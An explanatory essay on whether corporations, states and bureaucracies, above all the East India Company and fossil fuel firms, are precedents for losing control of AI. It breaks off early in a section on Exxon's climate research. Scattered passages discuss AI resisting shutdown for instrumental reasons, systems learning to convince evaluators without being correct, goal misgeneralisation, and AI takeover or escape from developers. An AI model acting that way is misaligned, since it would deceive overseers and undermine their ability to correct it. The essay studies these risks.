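# Corporations, Governments and Bureaucracies as Precedents for Losing Control of AI

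## What the comparison claims and who has made it

Companies, states and public agencies are artificial agents. People create them, give them purposes and grant them powers that no single person has, and some have pursued their purposes in ways that did serious harm to people who had no say. Several writers see this as a precedent for artificial intelligence. The simplest version of their claim is that humanity already lives among powerful artificial agents whose goals are not its own, so living with AI systems of that kind would not be entirely new.

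Some writers take the record of companies and governments as a warning about AI, and others take it as reassurance. A third group worries about companies instead and thinks AI distracts from them. Judging between these views requires some idea of what losing control of AI would be.

### Two meanings of losing control

The most widely backed definition of loss of control comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies. It defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems need capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that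 gives them the opportunity. The report concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight, rather than the passive kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

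Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that most of this discussion never establishes what control is. Their own definition looks at the person who has control and leaves open what that person controls. To be in control is to be able to set attainable goals, ones that would not come about anyway, and to reach them reliably. A farmer with a splendid harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. On their account, control takes four things:

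- the ability to set goals and to change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way (cyberneticians call this requisite variety);
- parts whose own goals fit well enough with those of the whole.

Damage to any of the four reduces somebody's control without necessarily increasing anyone else's. For example, courts that receive large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence lose some control over their own work, even though no AI system has taken over a court. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control to AI far below the level of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in all areas), and that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time.

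The choice of definition changes what a historical case can prove. The first definition concerns AI systems, so a trading company or a ministry can only be an analogy. Under the second, a farmer whose government takes the grain his family needs has lost control, so history supplies instances as well as analogies. But the second definition is so broad that it covers both a court with a backlog and the end of human self-government, and each case requires asking who lost control and at what level. The dispute over precedents is mostly about severe losses of control that nobody can easily reverse, so it is clearer to keep "loss of control" for the narrower meaning, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it.

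### Some basic terms

An organisation or an AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what the people it should serve want. For example, a satnav is misaligned if it finds the shortest route when the driver wanted the quickest. Misalignment does not require malice. Much of the worry about both AI and institutions is that they can harm people through indifference, because their goals take no account of those people, as a builder might pour concrete over an ants' nest.

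A proxy target is a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of what is wanted. A school that drills its pupils for the exam will raise their marks but may teach them little else. The same thing happens in AI training. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems became better at convincing human evaluators that they were right without becoming right more often. An AI can also become misaligned even if its target is good. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the usual spot. It had learned a different goal that fit the training just as well. Companies and ministries offer many parallels to the proxy problem because they write their targets down. Parallels to the coin experiment are harder to find,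 though one possible example appears below.

An instrumental goal, such as survival, money or influence, is worth having because it helps with almost any other aim. For example, a school-leaver who has no idea what to do in life can still see that savings would be useful.

Economists and political scientists have long studied the principal–agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to act in your interest. Car owners face it when a mechanic tells them the brakes need replacing. The parallel with AI is close but imperfect, because the mechanic already had interests before being hired, whereas an AI system gets whatever goals it has from a training process that its developers run but cannot fully predict.

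### The state as artificial man, the organisation as machine

The comparison is older than computers. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes reasoned that if life is only a motion of limbs, then a watch that moves itself has a kind of artificial life, and people can make artificial animals. He described the heart as a spring, the nerves as strings and the joints as wheels. He considered the state the greatest of these creations, an "artificial man" that is larger and stronger than a natural one and that people built for their protection.

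Hobbes meant this as a recommendation. He was writing just after a civil war and thought the alternative to such a machine was endless violence. The political theorist David Runciman points out in *The Handover* (2023) that Hobbes did not think the machine was clever. Hobbes believed that people in groups tend to be stupider than the same people alone, and he wanted a state that would work even with a fool in charge. Its superhuman quality was its power to act. The oldest version of the comparison therefore supports only half of the modern worry, because it describes an artificial agent much stronger than its makers but not one that could outwit them.

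Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), linked the comparison to computing. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1954) worried about decision-making machines that carry out instructions to the letter. He illustrated the danger with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for a sum of money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. A machine that could learn would be less literal, but this did not reassure Wiener, because it would not be bound to decide as its makers would have. He extended the point to "machines of flesh and blood", meaning bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations. He argued that when an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little that they are alive.

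Wiener's argument applies only to organisations that use their members in this way, and not every organisation does so all the time. An official who refuses an order, or tells a newspaper about it, is no longer acting as a cog. Only particular cases can show how often that happens and whether it makes any difference.

Wiener also had a second worry, which later versions of the comparison often drop. In 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed one of Wiener's earlier books in *Le Monde* and imagined a machine that would govern. Wiener thought such a machine far too crude to gain control over humanity by itself. He feared that one group of people would use it to tighten their hold on everybody else, or that political leaders, even without the machine, would adopt techniques just as indifferent to human beings.

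### Kuipers on corporations as intelligent agents

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, made the fullest early argument in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). The genus is the corporate entity, and its species include business corporations, governments, churches, unions and charities.

Kuipers starts from the definition of an agent in the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig: anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. (Russell has since made the comparison himself, using fossil fuel companies as the example.) A corporation easily fits this definition. It has goals, makes plans and spends resources on carrying them out, and it can own property, sign contracts and go to court. Some of its knowledge is in databases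 and memos, but most is in what its staff know and can do, including their sense of how things are done there. It also draws inferences, when somebody proposes a decision and other people check it against the company's goals and priorities before the company acts.

This alone establishes very little, because the definition covers almost anything, even a thermostat, which senses and acts. Kuipers needs to show that a corporation can be an agent distinct from the people in it, and his evidence is Apple's dismissal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. If Jobs and Apple had been the same agent, Apple could not have fired him. Kuipers concedes that one could describe the episode as politics among senior managers. He thinks both descriptions are true, just as a contest between excitatory and inhibitory signals in a brain is also a person making a choice. A corporation's independence from its people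 is a matter of degree. A tiny firm has no aims apart from its owner's, whereas in a large one even the chief executive keeps the job only while others see his or her actions as serving the company's goals.

This seems right, but the example is awkward for Kuipers's further claim that a corporation's internal checks do a fairly good job of stopping even a founder from changing its priorities, since Jobs came back to Apple in 1997 and changed a great deal. Still, a large organisation can be a group agent, meaning that it makes sense to ascribe to it beliefs and goals on which it acts, without necessarily claiming that it has an inner life. Chin and colleagues also say that corporations "want" shareholder value in a purely functional sense, and they treat sufficiently goal-directed AI systems the same way.

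A corporation has no natural lifespan, but it can run out of money or be taken over by a rival. Those that guard their wealth and fend off threats are the ones that last, so over time the remaining corporations behave as if survival were their goal, whether or not anyone decided it should be. Kuipers calls this Darwinian selection, and he thinks it also affects politics. A corporation's wealth can compound for longer than any person's savings, and it buys influence over voters and therefore over the laws that say what corporations may do. The official goal of raising shareholder value also fits the pattern, because the value stays available to the company as long as the shareholders do not all sell.

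A corporation also has no conscience. Apart from the law, shame and guilt do much to keep people decent, but a corporation as such cannot feel them. It may therefore treat a fine as one more cost of doing business.

Together these points explain why Kuipers worried more about corporations than about robots. Humans design robots, which may or may not have a drive to survive, while the process that creates corporations gives them one. Corporations already controlled a large share of the world's wealth and dealt with most governments at least as equals. He considered the risks from hostile robots, or from a "Singularity" of runaway machine intelligence, very small. He thought humans faced subjugation by corporations rather than extinction, and compared their position to that of chickens and dairy cows.

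The ranking has held up less well than the rest of the argument. It rests on the assumption that a drive to survive must come from selection or a designer, but survival is also an instrumental goal. An AI system that can plan has a reason to keep running whatever its task is, because it cannot finish the task once someone has switched it off. Bengio and colleagues accordingly list resistance to shutdown among the things a misaligned system might do, and such resistance does not require selection over many generations of robots. Kuipers himself allowed for a possible exception to his ranking. He imagined a corporation, perhaps in finance, that automation had left without workers or even shareholders, and he thought corporations might plausibly work towards this.

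Kuipers did not regard the outcome as fixed. On his reading, American law allows a board to consider workers, customers and the environment so long as it can justify this by the long-term interests of shareholders. Many people say the law obliges companies to put profit above everything, and some judgments appear to support them, from a 1919 case against Ford to a 2010 case against the founders of Craigslist. If Kuipers is right, ruthlessness would be a common habit that companies could change, not a legal duty. He hoped that companies might find a way to draw on the moral sense of the people inside them instead of overriding it. This remedy has no obvious counterpart for an AI system, which has no people inside it.

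### Slow AI and the First Singularity

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross put the idea more memorably in "Dude, you broke the Future!", a talk he gave to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. He told the audience that corporations are very old, very slow AIs. He dated their invention to some time between 1553 and 1844. In 1844, Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee, whereas founders had previously needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament.

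Stross compared corporations to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to increase the number of paperclips. The AI can improve itself but cannot change its goal, and it eventually tries to turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips, regardless of the effect on the people who built it. A company has an overt goal, such as making cars or beer or selling life insurance, and an implicit goal of earning revenue, without which it goes bankrupt or a bigger company takes it over. It usually earns revenue by pursuing its overt goal, but sometimes it tries to change its environment so that it gets revenue whether or not it meets that goal, for instance by fighting over the laws that govern its industry.

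A company can pursue an implicit goal, such as revenue, without anyone writing it into the charter. This makes the implicit goal the closest institutional parallel to the AI agent that learned to go to the coin's usual spot instead of to the coin. As long as customers are well informed and the law is firm, a brewery pursuing revenue looks much the same from outside as one trying to make good beer, and their behavior differs only when circumstances change.

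One of Stross's own figures fits poorly with the idea that a corporation is an agent with an overriding drive to survive. He said that a company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms typically lasted 60 years in the 1950s but under 20 by 2017, largely because companies absorb one another. It might be more accurate to say that the corporate form persists while individual corporations come and go. In that case, some of the power that Kuipers ascribed to undying firms belongs to the system of rules and markets around them.

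Stross shared Kuipers's doubts about AI. He dismissed the Singularity as a religious story told in technical terms and saw little sign that human-like, self-directed AI would arrive soon. Stross was judging the technology of 2017 and Kuipers that of 2012, but their case about corporations does not depend on those forecasts.

Runciman extended the comparison to states and took AI more seriously. In his account, modern states and corporations, which spread from the seventeenth century onwards, are both the forerunners of AI and its makers, since only they had the power to build it. They brought about what he calls the First Singularity, in which economic growth took off after millennia of near stagnation and life expectancy more than doubled. He thinks they could do this because, like machines, they can be copied from place to place and work in settings as different as Denmark and South Korea.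 He weighs these gains against global wars, colonial exploitation and environmental degradation.

Runciman also sets limits on the comparison. He says a state differs from a robot because it has no body to touch, and from an AI because it is no smarter than the people who run it. All three have agency, the capacity to make things happen in the world. States and corporations have so far never fully escaped their human make-up, and Runciman fears that AI may let them. This danger is different from developers losing control of an AI system, and either could occur without the other.

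More recently, writers on AI risk have begun to compile long lists of precedents that match each feared failure of a superintelligent AI with historical counterparts. The lists include the East India Company and the Janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' slave soldiers, who killed a sultan who tried to reform them. These lists show that the patterns are common and occur in very different settings. They are poor evidence of how often things go wrong, because they leave out cases such as hired armies that served their term and went home. Some also include cancers, invasive rabbits and individual conquerors alongside companies and states, which makes it hard to say which shared property is supposed to make the lesson apply to AI.

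### Three uses of the comparison

People who say that corporations are like AI may be arguing for quite different conclusions.

One claim based on the comparison is that the risk from AI is real. If people have repeatedly built powerful agents whose goals left other people out, and then struggled to correct them, nobody can dismiss a misaligned AI as science fiction. The argument shows that such failures are possible, but not how likely they are. Anyone who uses it must also show that whatever went wrong in the organisation would go wrong in an AI system too, and for a similar reason.

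The same history can also be used to argue that the risk is manageable. Humanity has lived with superhuman agents for some four centuries and is richer and longer-lived than before. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, has argued that the standard case for AI catastrophe proves too much, because it would also apply to corporations, and the world has survived those. Runciman's account of benefits and harms could support this view as easily as it supports alarm. The argument assumes that whatever kept organisations within bounds would also work on AI. Critics of the comparison, such as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, deny this. Yudkowsky has listed the ways in which a company falls short of a superintelligence.

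Others hold that corporations are the real danger, as Kuipers did in 2012 and Stross in 2017. The weblog Boing Boing (2017), reporting Stross's talk, attributed the same view to the writer Ted Chiang and added that technology billionaires fear runaway AI because they are projecting onto computers their fears of the businesses they nominally command. That may be true of some billionaires, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. It also fails to explain where the worry came from, since Bengio and colleagues trace it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Wiener, mathematicians who had no such businesses to fear. The stronger version of the view leaves out the billionaires' motives and holds that AI is most likely to do great harm in the service of a company or state that is already indifferent to the people it harms. This is compatible with believing that the AI might escape the company's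 control.

The three uses often rest on the same facts. For example, organisations are made of people, who can refuse, leak, strike or vote. This supports the case that organisations are manageable. It weakens the warning that AI would be as hard to correct as a company, but supports the warning that AI would be even harder to correct.

### Five questions for each case

Whether a given episode supports any of these uses depends on details that a general comparison leaves out. Five questions bring them out.

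1. *What was the goal, and whom did it leave out?* This separates indifference from deliberate cruelty, and it shows whether a proxy target was involved. An organisation that set out to hurt people is a poor precedent for a misaligned AI, however much harm it did.

2. *Who knew of the harm?* If nobody in charge knew, better information might have been enough. If they knew and carried on, then monitoring alone would not have helped, and the same may go for monitoring an AI system.

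3. *Who could have stopped it?* Every organisation has an overseer, meaning whoever has the formal power to correct or stop it: a parliament, a court, a board, a ruling party. An overseer may have that power and lack the facts, or have both and profit from looking away.

4. *How did the organisation keep going?* Money, political influence, secrecy and the sheer usefulness of the organisation to its overseer are all possible answers. Some of them are instrumental goals of the kind that an AI system might also pursue. Others, such as the career worries of middle managers, have no clear equivalent in a machine.

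5. *What ended or checked it?* A great deal turns on human dependence, an organisation's need for people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers or customers, which gives those people some hold over it. Where the check came from there, one has to ask what would take its place with an agent that needs none of them. The time it took matters too, since a correction that arrives after fifteen years may have been good enough for a slow organisation and would be far too late for a fast AI system.

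## The East India Company: a trading firm that came to rule Bengal

The English East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants who wanted to import spices. In 1765 it took over tax collection in Bengal, then one of the richest regions in the world, and by the 1850s it governed most of India. Within five years of the 1765 takeover, Bengal suffered a famine that killed at least a million people. The British state had created the Company but was slow to bring it under control, and only ended its rule in 1858. Writers on AI use the case as evidence both that an agent with few resources can end up ruling millions of people, and that a government can recover control of an organisation that has outgrown it.

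### From trading posts to tax collection

Elizabeth I granted the Company a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope, but accounts differ on what else she granted. *The AI Raj*, Allison Stanger's 2025 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes a narrow charter that let the Company only set up trading posts, negotiate with local rulers and defend its commercial interests. The historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the Company, writes that the charter let it found colonies and wage war from the start. His essay appeared in the *New York Times* in August 2026, and DT Next reprinted it as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*. Charles II granted the explicit power to make war in 1661, and the right to mint coins followed in 1677. So the Company gained its powers at least partly because English monarchs kept widening its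 mandate, presumably to save themselves the expense of defending it.

The early forts protected trade. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) recounts that in 1639 Francis Day, one of the Company's merchants, was looking for a site on India's south-east coast near good weavers, where ships could anchor and the Company could build a fort. That fort became Fort St George, and the city of Madras grew up around it. Forts needed garrisons, and Europeans were scarce and expensive, so the Company recruited Indian soldiers (sepoys) to serve under a small number of European officers.

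After 1707 the Mughal Empire, which had ruled most of India, began to break up. Tirthankar Roy's *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (2010) describes what followed as a market for protection. Rulers of rich provinces with weak armies paid stronger neighbours to defend them or leave them alone. The Company had soldiers, so it could sell protection too.

In 1757 Robert Clive, who commanded the Company's troops, conspired against the nawab, Bengal's ruler, with the province's leading bankers and Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals. At the Battle of Plassey the Company's force of about 3,000 men, some 900 of them European, faced more than 50,000, but Mir Jafar held back a large part of the nawab's army. Roy cites an Indian historian who called Plassey a transaction, not a battle. Mir Jafar became nawab and owed his position to the Company. The Company won a second war in 1764, and the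 following year the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces.

### How taxes paid for soldiers

From then on the Company could use Indian taxes to pay for Indian soldiers, who could conquer or intimidate more taxpayers. Roy's estimates of state revenue, in millions of pounds, show the result:

| Year | The Company's territories | All other Indian states |
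|---|---|---|
| c. 1707 | – | 38 |
| 1764 | 3 | no estimate |
| 1800 | 8 | 14–21 |
| 1818 | 13 | no estimate |
| 1853 | 21 | 13 |

The Company had about 70,000 soldiers in the late eighteenth century, and its standing army reached 153,000 in 1808, according to Roy. Dalrymple gives a higher figure, 200,000 in 1803, and says this was about twice the size of the British army.

Roy emphasises land and institutions in explaining why the Company won. Bengal yielded about £52 of revenue per square mile in 1795, against £14 in the southern state of Mysore a few years later. Many Indian rulers rewarded their commanders with rights over land and taxes, so each war left the central government weaker, whereas the Company paid regular wages. The Company also made landlords' estates easier to sell, so that it could auction the land of anyone who failed to deliver the tax. Heavy military spending does not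 explain its success. It spent 81 per cent of its revenue on the army in 1796–97, but its main rivals, the Marathas of western India, had spent about the same share around 1780. Superior weapons do not explain it either, since Indian rulers bought similar guns and hired European officers.

The Company still had to borrow. By 1809 its interest-bearing debt was more than three times its annual revenue, and it had raised about 90 per cent of its war finance in India. Dalrymple (2019), in *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj*, therefore attributes much of the conquest to Indian credit. A review in the Indian magazine Open quotes a stronger claim from one of Roy's books, that the Company came to rule India "because many Indians wanted it to rule India". This is probably much truer of the bankers and merchants than of the farmers, since the bankers and merchants feared the collapse of the state more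 than they feared British rule. In his paper, Roy is more cautious even about the bankers. He notes that they and the Company often distrusted each other, and he thinks stable revenue did more to attract credit than credit did to produce stability.

The Company seems to have expanded without a master plan. For at least thirty years after Plassey, mainstream opinion in British politics condemned wars of conquest as bad for a trading company. Roy thinks the army grew more because of immediate fears about Indian rivals than because of long-term planning. Each step made sense as a way to protect the last, so territory became an instrumental goal for a company that had set out to trade.

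### The famine of 1769–70

The rains were poor in 1768 and failed across much of Bengal and Bihar in 1769. This ruined the winter crop, which normally supplied about 70 per cent of Bengal's rice. By 1770 rice cost on average six times as much as in 1768. The Company had taken over taxation while the nawab's officials still ran the civil government, which left nobody clearly responsible for relief.

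The Company's officials knew early on that a crisis was coming. In September 1769 Muhammad Reza Khan, who ran the nawab's administration, warned the governor about the drought, and John Cartier, the governor's deputy, wrote to London. The Council in Calcutta bought 120,000 maunds of rice, roughly 4,500 tonnes, for its army. In January 1770 Cartier, now governor, proposed reducing the land tax by about 7 per cent in the worst districts. Ten days later he dropped the idea because the revenue was still coming in. That spring the Council raised the tax by 10 per cent, on Reza Khan's advice. Famine Tales' *Chhiattor-er Monnontor [The Bengal Famine of 1769-70]* notes that the Company thereby collected more in the famine year of 1770–71 than in the year of scarcity before it. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, told the directors that officials had kept the revenue up by violence.

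The Company did provide some relief. It paid almost half the cost of centres that handed out rice in Murshidabad, the nawab's capital, and similar schemes fed about 3,000 people a day in Calcutta and Burdwan. It also tried to stop people from cornering the grain market, but many of its employees and their Indian agents were doing so. An officer wrote from Calcutta in September 1770 that balls and concerts continued while people lay dead and dying under the windows. His letter, which the Country Dance and Song Society has catalogued, was in print by May 1771.

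Cartier's change of mind shows the danger of a proxy target. He took steady payments as a sign that the province could afford the tax. But collectors could use force, and desperate families could sell their cattle or eat their seed grain, so revenue held up long after people had begun to starve.

Nobody in Calcutta wanted farmers to die, and the Company had selfish reasons to keep them alive, but it still taxed them through the famine. In two districts where evidence survives, between a third and a half of the dead were spinners and weavers, who made the kind of cloth that the Company exported, and much farmland went untilled the following year. This counts against the view that people are protected when those in power depend on them. Such dependence seems to help only when those in power look far enough ahead, or when people can withhold what they provide. Starving farmers could do little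 except leave, as many did.

Estimates of deaths in the Bengal famine of 1769-70 range from about one million to ten million. The higher figure goes back to Company officials, who estimated in the early 1770s that a third of Bengal's people had died. Borah's *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70* still uses it. The demographer Tim Dyson finds this figure barely credible. There was no census, many Company administrators rarely left Calcutta, and the few local reports came from unrepresentative places. Officials who found a deserted village might also have counted people who had moved away as dead. The historian Rajat Datta estimates about 1.2 million deaths, or 4 to 5 per cent of the population, which would still make the famine a catastrophe, though a much smaller one than the officials described.

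It is harder to say how much of the disaster was the Company's fault. Roy has argued elsewhere that no state of the time had the information or transport to cope with one of this size. But Indian rulers usually responded by giving landlords a tax holiday, and the landlords would then ease their demands on the farmers. The Company resisted doing this, partly because it did not trust the landlords or the officials who reported on them.

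### Employees who worked for themselves

The directors in London also had trouble controlling their own staff, a clear case of the principal–agent problem. Salaries were low, and men went to India to get rich through private trade and presents from local rulers. Clive received about £234,000 after Plassey. Other employees used the Company's exemption from customs duties to trade in goods such as salt and tobacco on their own account, which undercut Indian merchants and cost the nawab revenue. When Mir Kasim, Mir Jafar's successor, responded in 1763 by abolishing the duties for everybody, the Company's men in Bengal went to war with him, and that war ended with the Company collecting Bengal's taxes. Employees pursuing their own business therefore did as much as anyone to turn the firm into a government, while the firm bore much of the military cost.

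The Company had no single goal that everyone involved shared. Directors wanted dividends, employees wanted a fortune and a safe passage home, and British ministers wanted a share of the proceeds. But all of them benefited when more money came out of Bengal, and none of them had to answer to the people who paid. An organisation can therefore push consistently in one direction even if its members are cheating each other. Their quarrels did affect how well the Company protected its own interests. A company that served only its shareholders would probably have fought fewer wars and might not have needed a rescue in 1772.

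The Company's internal conflicts are a mixed precedent for AI. They did not protect Bengal from the Company, but they did produce rivals and disappointed colleagues who carried accusations back to London. Parliament relied on these people for much of what it knew about the Company.

### Why Parliament was slow

Parliament oversaw the Company, and about 40 per cent of MPs held its shares, according to Dalrymple. As early as 1693, a parliamentary investigation had found the Company guilty of bribery and insider trading after it used shares to buy influence. The Company then turned to backing friendly candidates.

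The state also had a financial stake in the Company. The Company's trade already brought in customs duties, and in 1767 the government demanded £400,000 a year as its share of the new revenue, so it began to profit from Bengal's taxes just before the famine. *Company-state at home* (Hutkova, Dal Bó and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Company was part of Britain's fiscal system, and that the state's capacity to tax did not come only from its own bureaucracy. A minister who cracked down on the Company would have put his own budget at risk.

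A letter from Calcutta took about six months to reach London. Cartier's warning of September 1769 would have arrived in the spring of 1770, and even an immediate reply could not have reached Bengal until the autumn, by which time most of the famine's victims were dead. Parliament could punish and reform afterwards, but neither it nor the directors could intervene during a crisis, so the delay favoured the men in Calcutta over everyone in London.

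### How Britain regained control

The Company's need for money, rather than the famine, gave Parliament the chance to intervene. The Company had borrowed and paid dividends because it expected revenue from Bengal to rise. In June 1772 Alexander Fordyce, a banker who had speculated in Company shares, fled his office with debts of £550,000, and bank failures spread through Britain and into Europe. By the autumn the directors were asking for a bailout. The government lent the Company £1.4 million in 1773 and let it ship its unsold tea directly to America, where colonists threw some of it into Boston harbour. Dalrymple blames the tea measure for the loss of the thirteen colonies, though the colonists had other grievances.

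Parliament attached conditions to the rescue, and tightened its hold over the next 85 years:

- **1773:** It created a governor-general and a supreme court in Bengal, banned senior officials from private trade, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence on revenue and war.
- **1784:** It set up a Board of Control, through which ministers could direct the Company's civil, military and tax policy. The directors kept the trade and most appointments.
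- **1813:** It ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India, except in tea, but left it the China trade.
- **1833:** It took away the China monopoly and told the Company to stop trading altogether. The Company went on governing India, and its shareholders received a fixed dividend out of Indian taxes.
- **1858:** After a great uprising the previous year, it transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown. The Company itself lasted until 1874.

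Dalrymple concludes that states can bring corporations under control, but that doing so with the Company took 85 years and a great deal of bloodshed. This is too harsh on Parliament in one respect, because ministers had legal power over the most important decisions by 1784, nineteen years after the Company took over Bengal's taxes. Talking Points Memo describes a stage when shareholders still received the profits while the government decided policy.

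In another respect, the delay mattered less than what Parliament did with its power. The 1784 Act condemned schemes of conquest in India as contrary to the nation's wishes and honour, yet most of the conquest came afterwards, much of it under governors-general chosen by ministers. Prosecuting individuals did not help much either. Parliament impeached Hastings, but his trial, which opened in 1788, lasted seven years and ended in acquittal. Britain did regain control of the Company, but for the people of Bengal, who had no vote in any of this, the transfer of 1858 replaced one foreign ruler with another. Dalrymple says that India's economic exploitation continued much as before. Indians did not regain control of the country until 1947.

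Indian soldiers, known as sepoys, were the other check on the Company. In 1857 a large part of its Bengal army mutinied, and the rebellion spread across northern India. The Company could not rule without sepoys, and after many of them rebelled, it lost its political support in London too. Its dependence on people did constrain it, but only after a century, and hundreds of thousands of people died. British rule continued after the Company's ended, because Britain could send its own troops.

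### What writers on AI take from the case

Stanger sees danger in gradual transfers of public power to technology firms, each justified by efficiency. She argues that the Company's transformation was so gradual that few people at the time noticed it, and that AI firms are compressing centuries of such change into months. Her claim about the Company is doubtful. The grant of 1765 was a formal, public event from which many people in London profited, and within two years the British government was demanding a share of the money.

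Stanger's main modern example, the Department of Government Efficiency, also fits only loosely. Elon Musk's staff gained access to federal databases through it in 2025, but it was an arm of the presidency, and Musk left after a few months. Her argument about speed is stronger. She notes that a congressional inquiry takes months or years, while a company can change its software overnight. That gap would be worse than anything Parliament faced, because the Company's directors had to wait for the same ships as the government. A fast AI system could act many times while its overseer was still reading the first report.

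Dalrymple worries more about how large firms affect the states that host them, by funding politicians, becoming too important to fail and taking over military functions. He also gives a recent example of a government trying to impose its will on a company. When the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Dalrymple contrasts this with 1773, when Parliament intervened to restrain a company's violence. An overseer with the power to correct an organisation does not necessarily make it safer.

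These essays are mostly about powerful people and firms, but the case also bears on AI systems that seize power for themselves. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo collects conquests by tiny forces. Hernán Cortés, for example, landed in Mexico with about 500 men and defeated an empire of several million. Kokotajlo argues that modest advantages, combined with local allies, can be enough. Clive's 3,000 men fit the pattern, and the Company is in some ways the better precedent, because its lead in weapons was small. It won by borrowing from one group of Indians, hiring another and taxing a third. An AI system's small starting position is therefore weak evidence of safety. But the Company also needed several decades and a collapsing empire around it, and an AI system might not face a society so divided.

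The comparison with AI fits less well when it comes to regaining control. Britain could take over the Company, despite its vast army, because almost everything that held it together was within British reach. Its directors and shareholders lived under British law, its senior officers were British subjects who hoped to go home, and its legal existence depended on a charter that Parliament could decline to renew. The Company never tried to use its army against Parliament, and it is hard to see how it could have. An AI system that had escaped its developers' control would not have the family ties and pensions that gave the Company's officers a reason to obey.

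Even a firm that stayed loyal to its owners might be harder for a government to take over today. Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, describes a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research so much that a company with a lead of a few months develops systems far beyond anyone else's. The police and the army might then have no defence against that company's AI except the AI itself. Cotra suggests requiring firms to sell outsiders any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Both rules need an outside body that can check compliance. Parliament had an easier task because it never needed the Company's soldiers to enforce the Acts of 1773 and 1784 in London.

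## Fossil fuel companies and what they knew about climate change

In an interview with John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*, reprinted in the NZ Herald, Stuart Russell suggested thinking of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system. Russell, who co-wrote the AI textbook from which Kuipers took his definition of an agent, said people had given the industry the wrong fixed objective, maximising profit, "and it has won". He called it "a machine that has human components but functions as a machine", and said it had outwitted the rest of the human race. If he is right, the industry is a more worrying precedent than the East India Company, which Parliament eventually took over.

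### Russell's argument

The interview gives only an outline. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, makes a similar argument about AI in general, and the two together come to roughly this:

1. People set up fossil fuel companies to maximise profit, and this objective stays the same when circumstances change.
2. Profit leaves out much that people care about, including a stable climate.
3. A capable agent with a fixed objective will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out, and will act in advance against anyone who might stop it.
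4. Fossil fuel companies are capable enough to prevail over everybody else.

The companies will therefore keep damaging the climate, and other people will fail to stop them. A more capable machine with an incomplete objective would then probably do even more damage.

Russell argues that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot say completely and correctly what they want. Profit is a proxy for what people want, and often a decent one.

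Oil company managers often fail to restrain their companies, even though they have to live in the same climate as everyone else. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) explains that companies pay executives and board members in share options, so the people who should control the company have the same incentive as the company.

Stuart Russell thinks blaming the fossil fuel companies is silly because "we're the ones who wrote the rules", according to World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, a summary of his talks for the BBC. This view is too generous to the companies if they helped to write the rules.

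### An uncounted cost

Suppose a firm earns $10 million by burning off waste gas, which costs 1.5 million other people $10 each. The world is $5 million worse off overall, but the firm's accounts include only its gain, so it has no financial reason to stop. Economists call the $15 million loss to others a negative externality.

A government that knew the size of the damage could charge the firm 15. The firm would then lose 5 by going ahead, so it would stop. A charge of 8 would still leave it a profit of 2. The threat of a lawsuit works similarly. If the victims could sue for everything they lost but had only an even chance of winning, the firm would expect to pay 7.5 and would carry on. It would stop only if their chance of winning were better than two in three.

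The firm also has a reason to fight the charge, since it could spend up to 10 million dollars doing so and still come out ahead. Each victim has only 10 dollars at stake, which hardly justifies an afternoon of writing to politicians. So the firm may well win despite having less at stake than all the victims combined, even if it is no cleverer than they are.

Thornhill's article compares carbon taxes with designing AI systems that reflect a range of human preferences. But a carbon tax adds only one missing item to a fixed objective, and Russell doubts that anyone could list all the missing items for a powerful AI. In *If We Succeed*, he instead proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and look for evidence of it in human behaviour. This uncertainty gives them a reason to let people switch them off. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) similarly argues that even if companies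 had to bear all the costs they impose on others, the economy would still not fully match human values.

### What ExxonMobil's scientists projected

In July 1977, James Black, a scientist at Exxon, briefed the company's management committee on the greenhouse effect. One of his graphs showed carbon dioxide making the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. The public learned of such briefings in 2015, when journalists found the company's documents.

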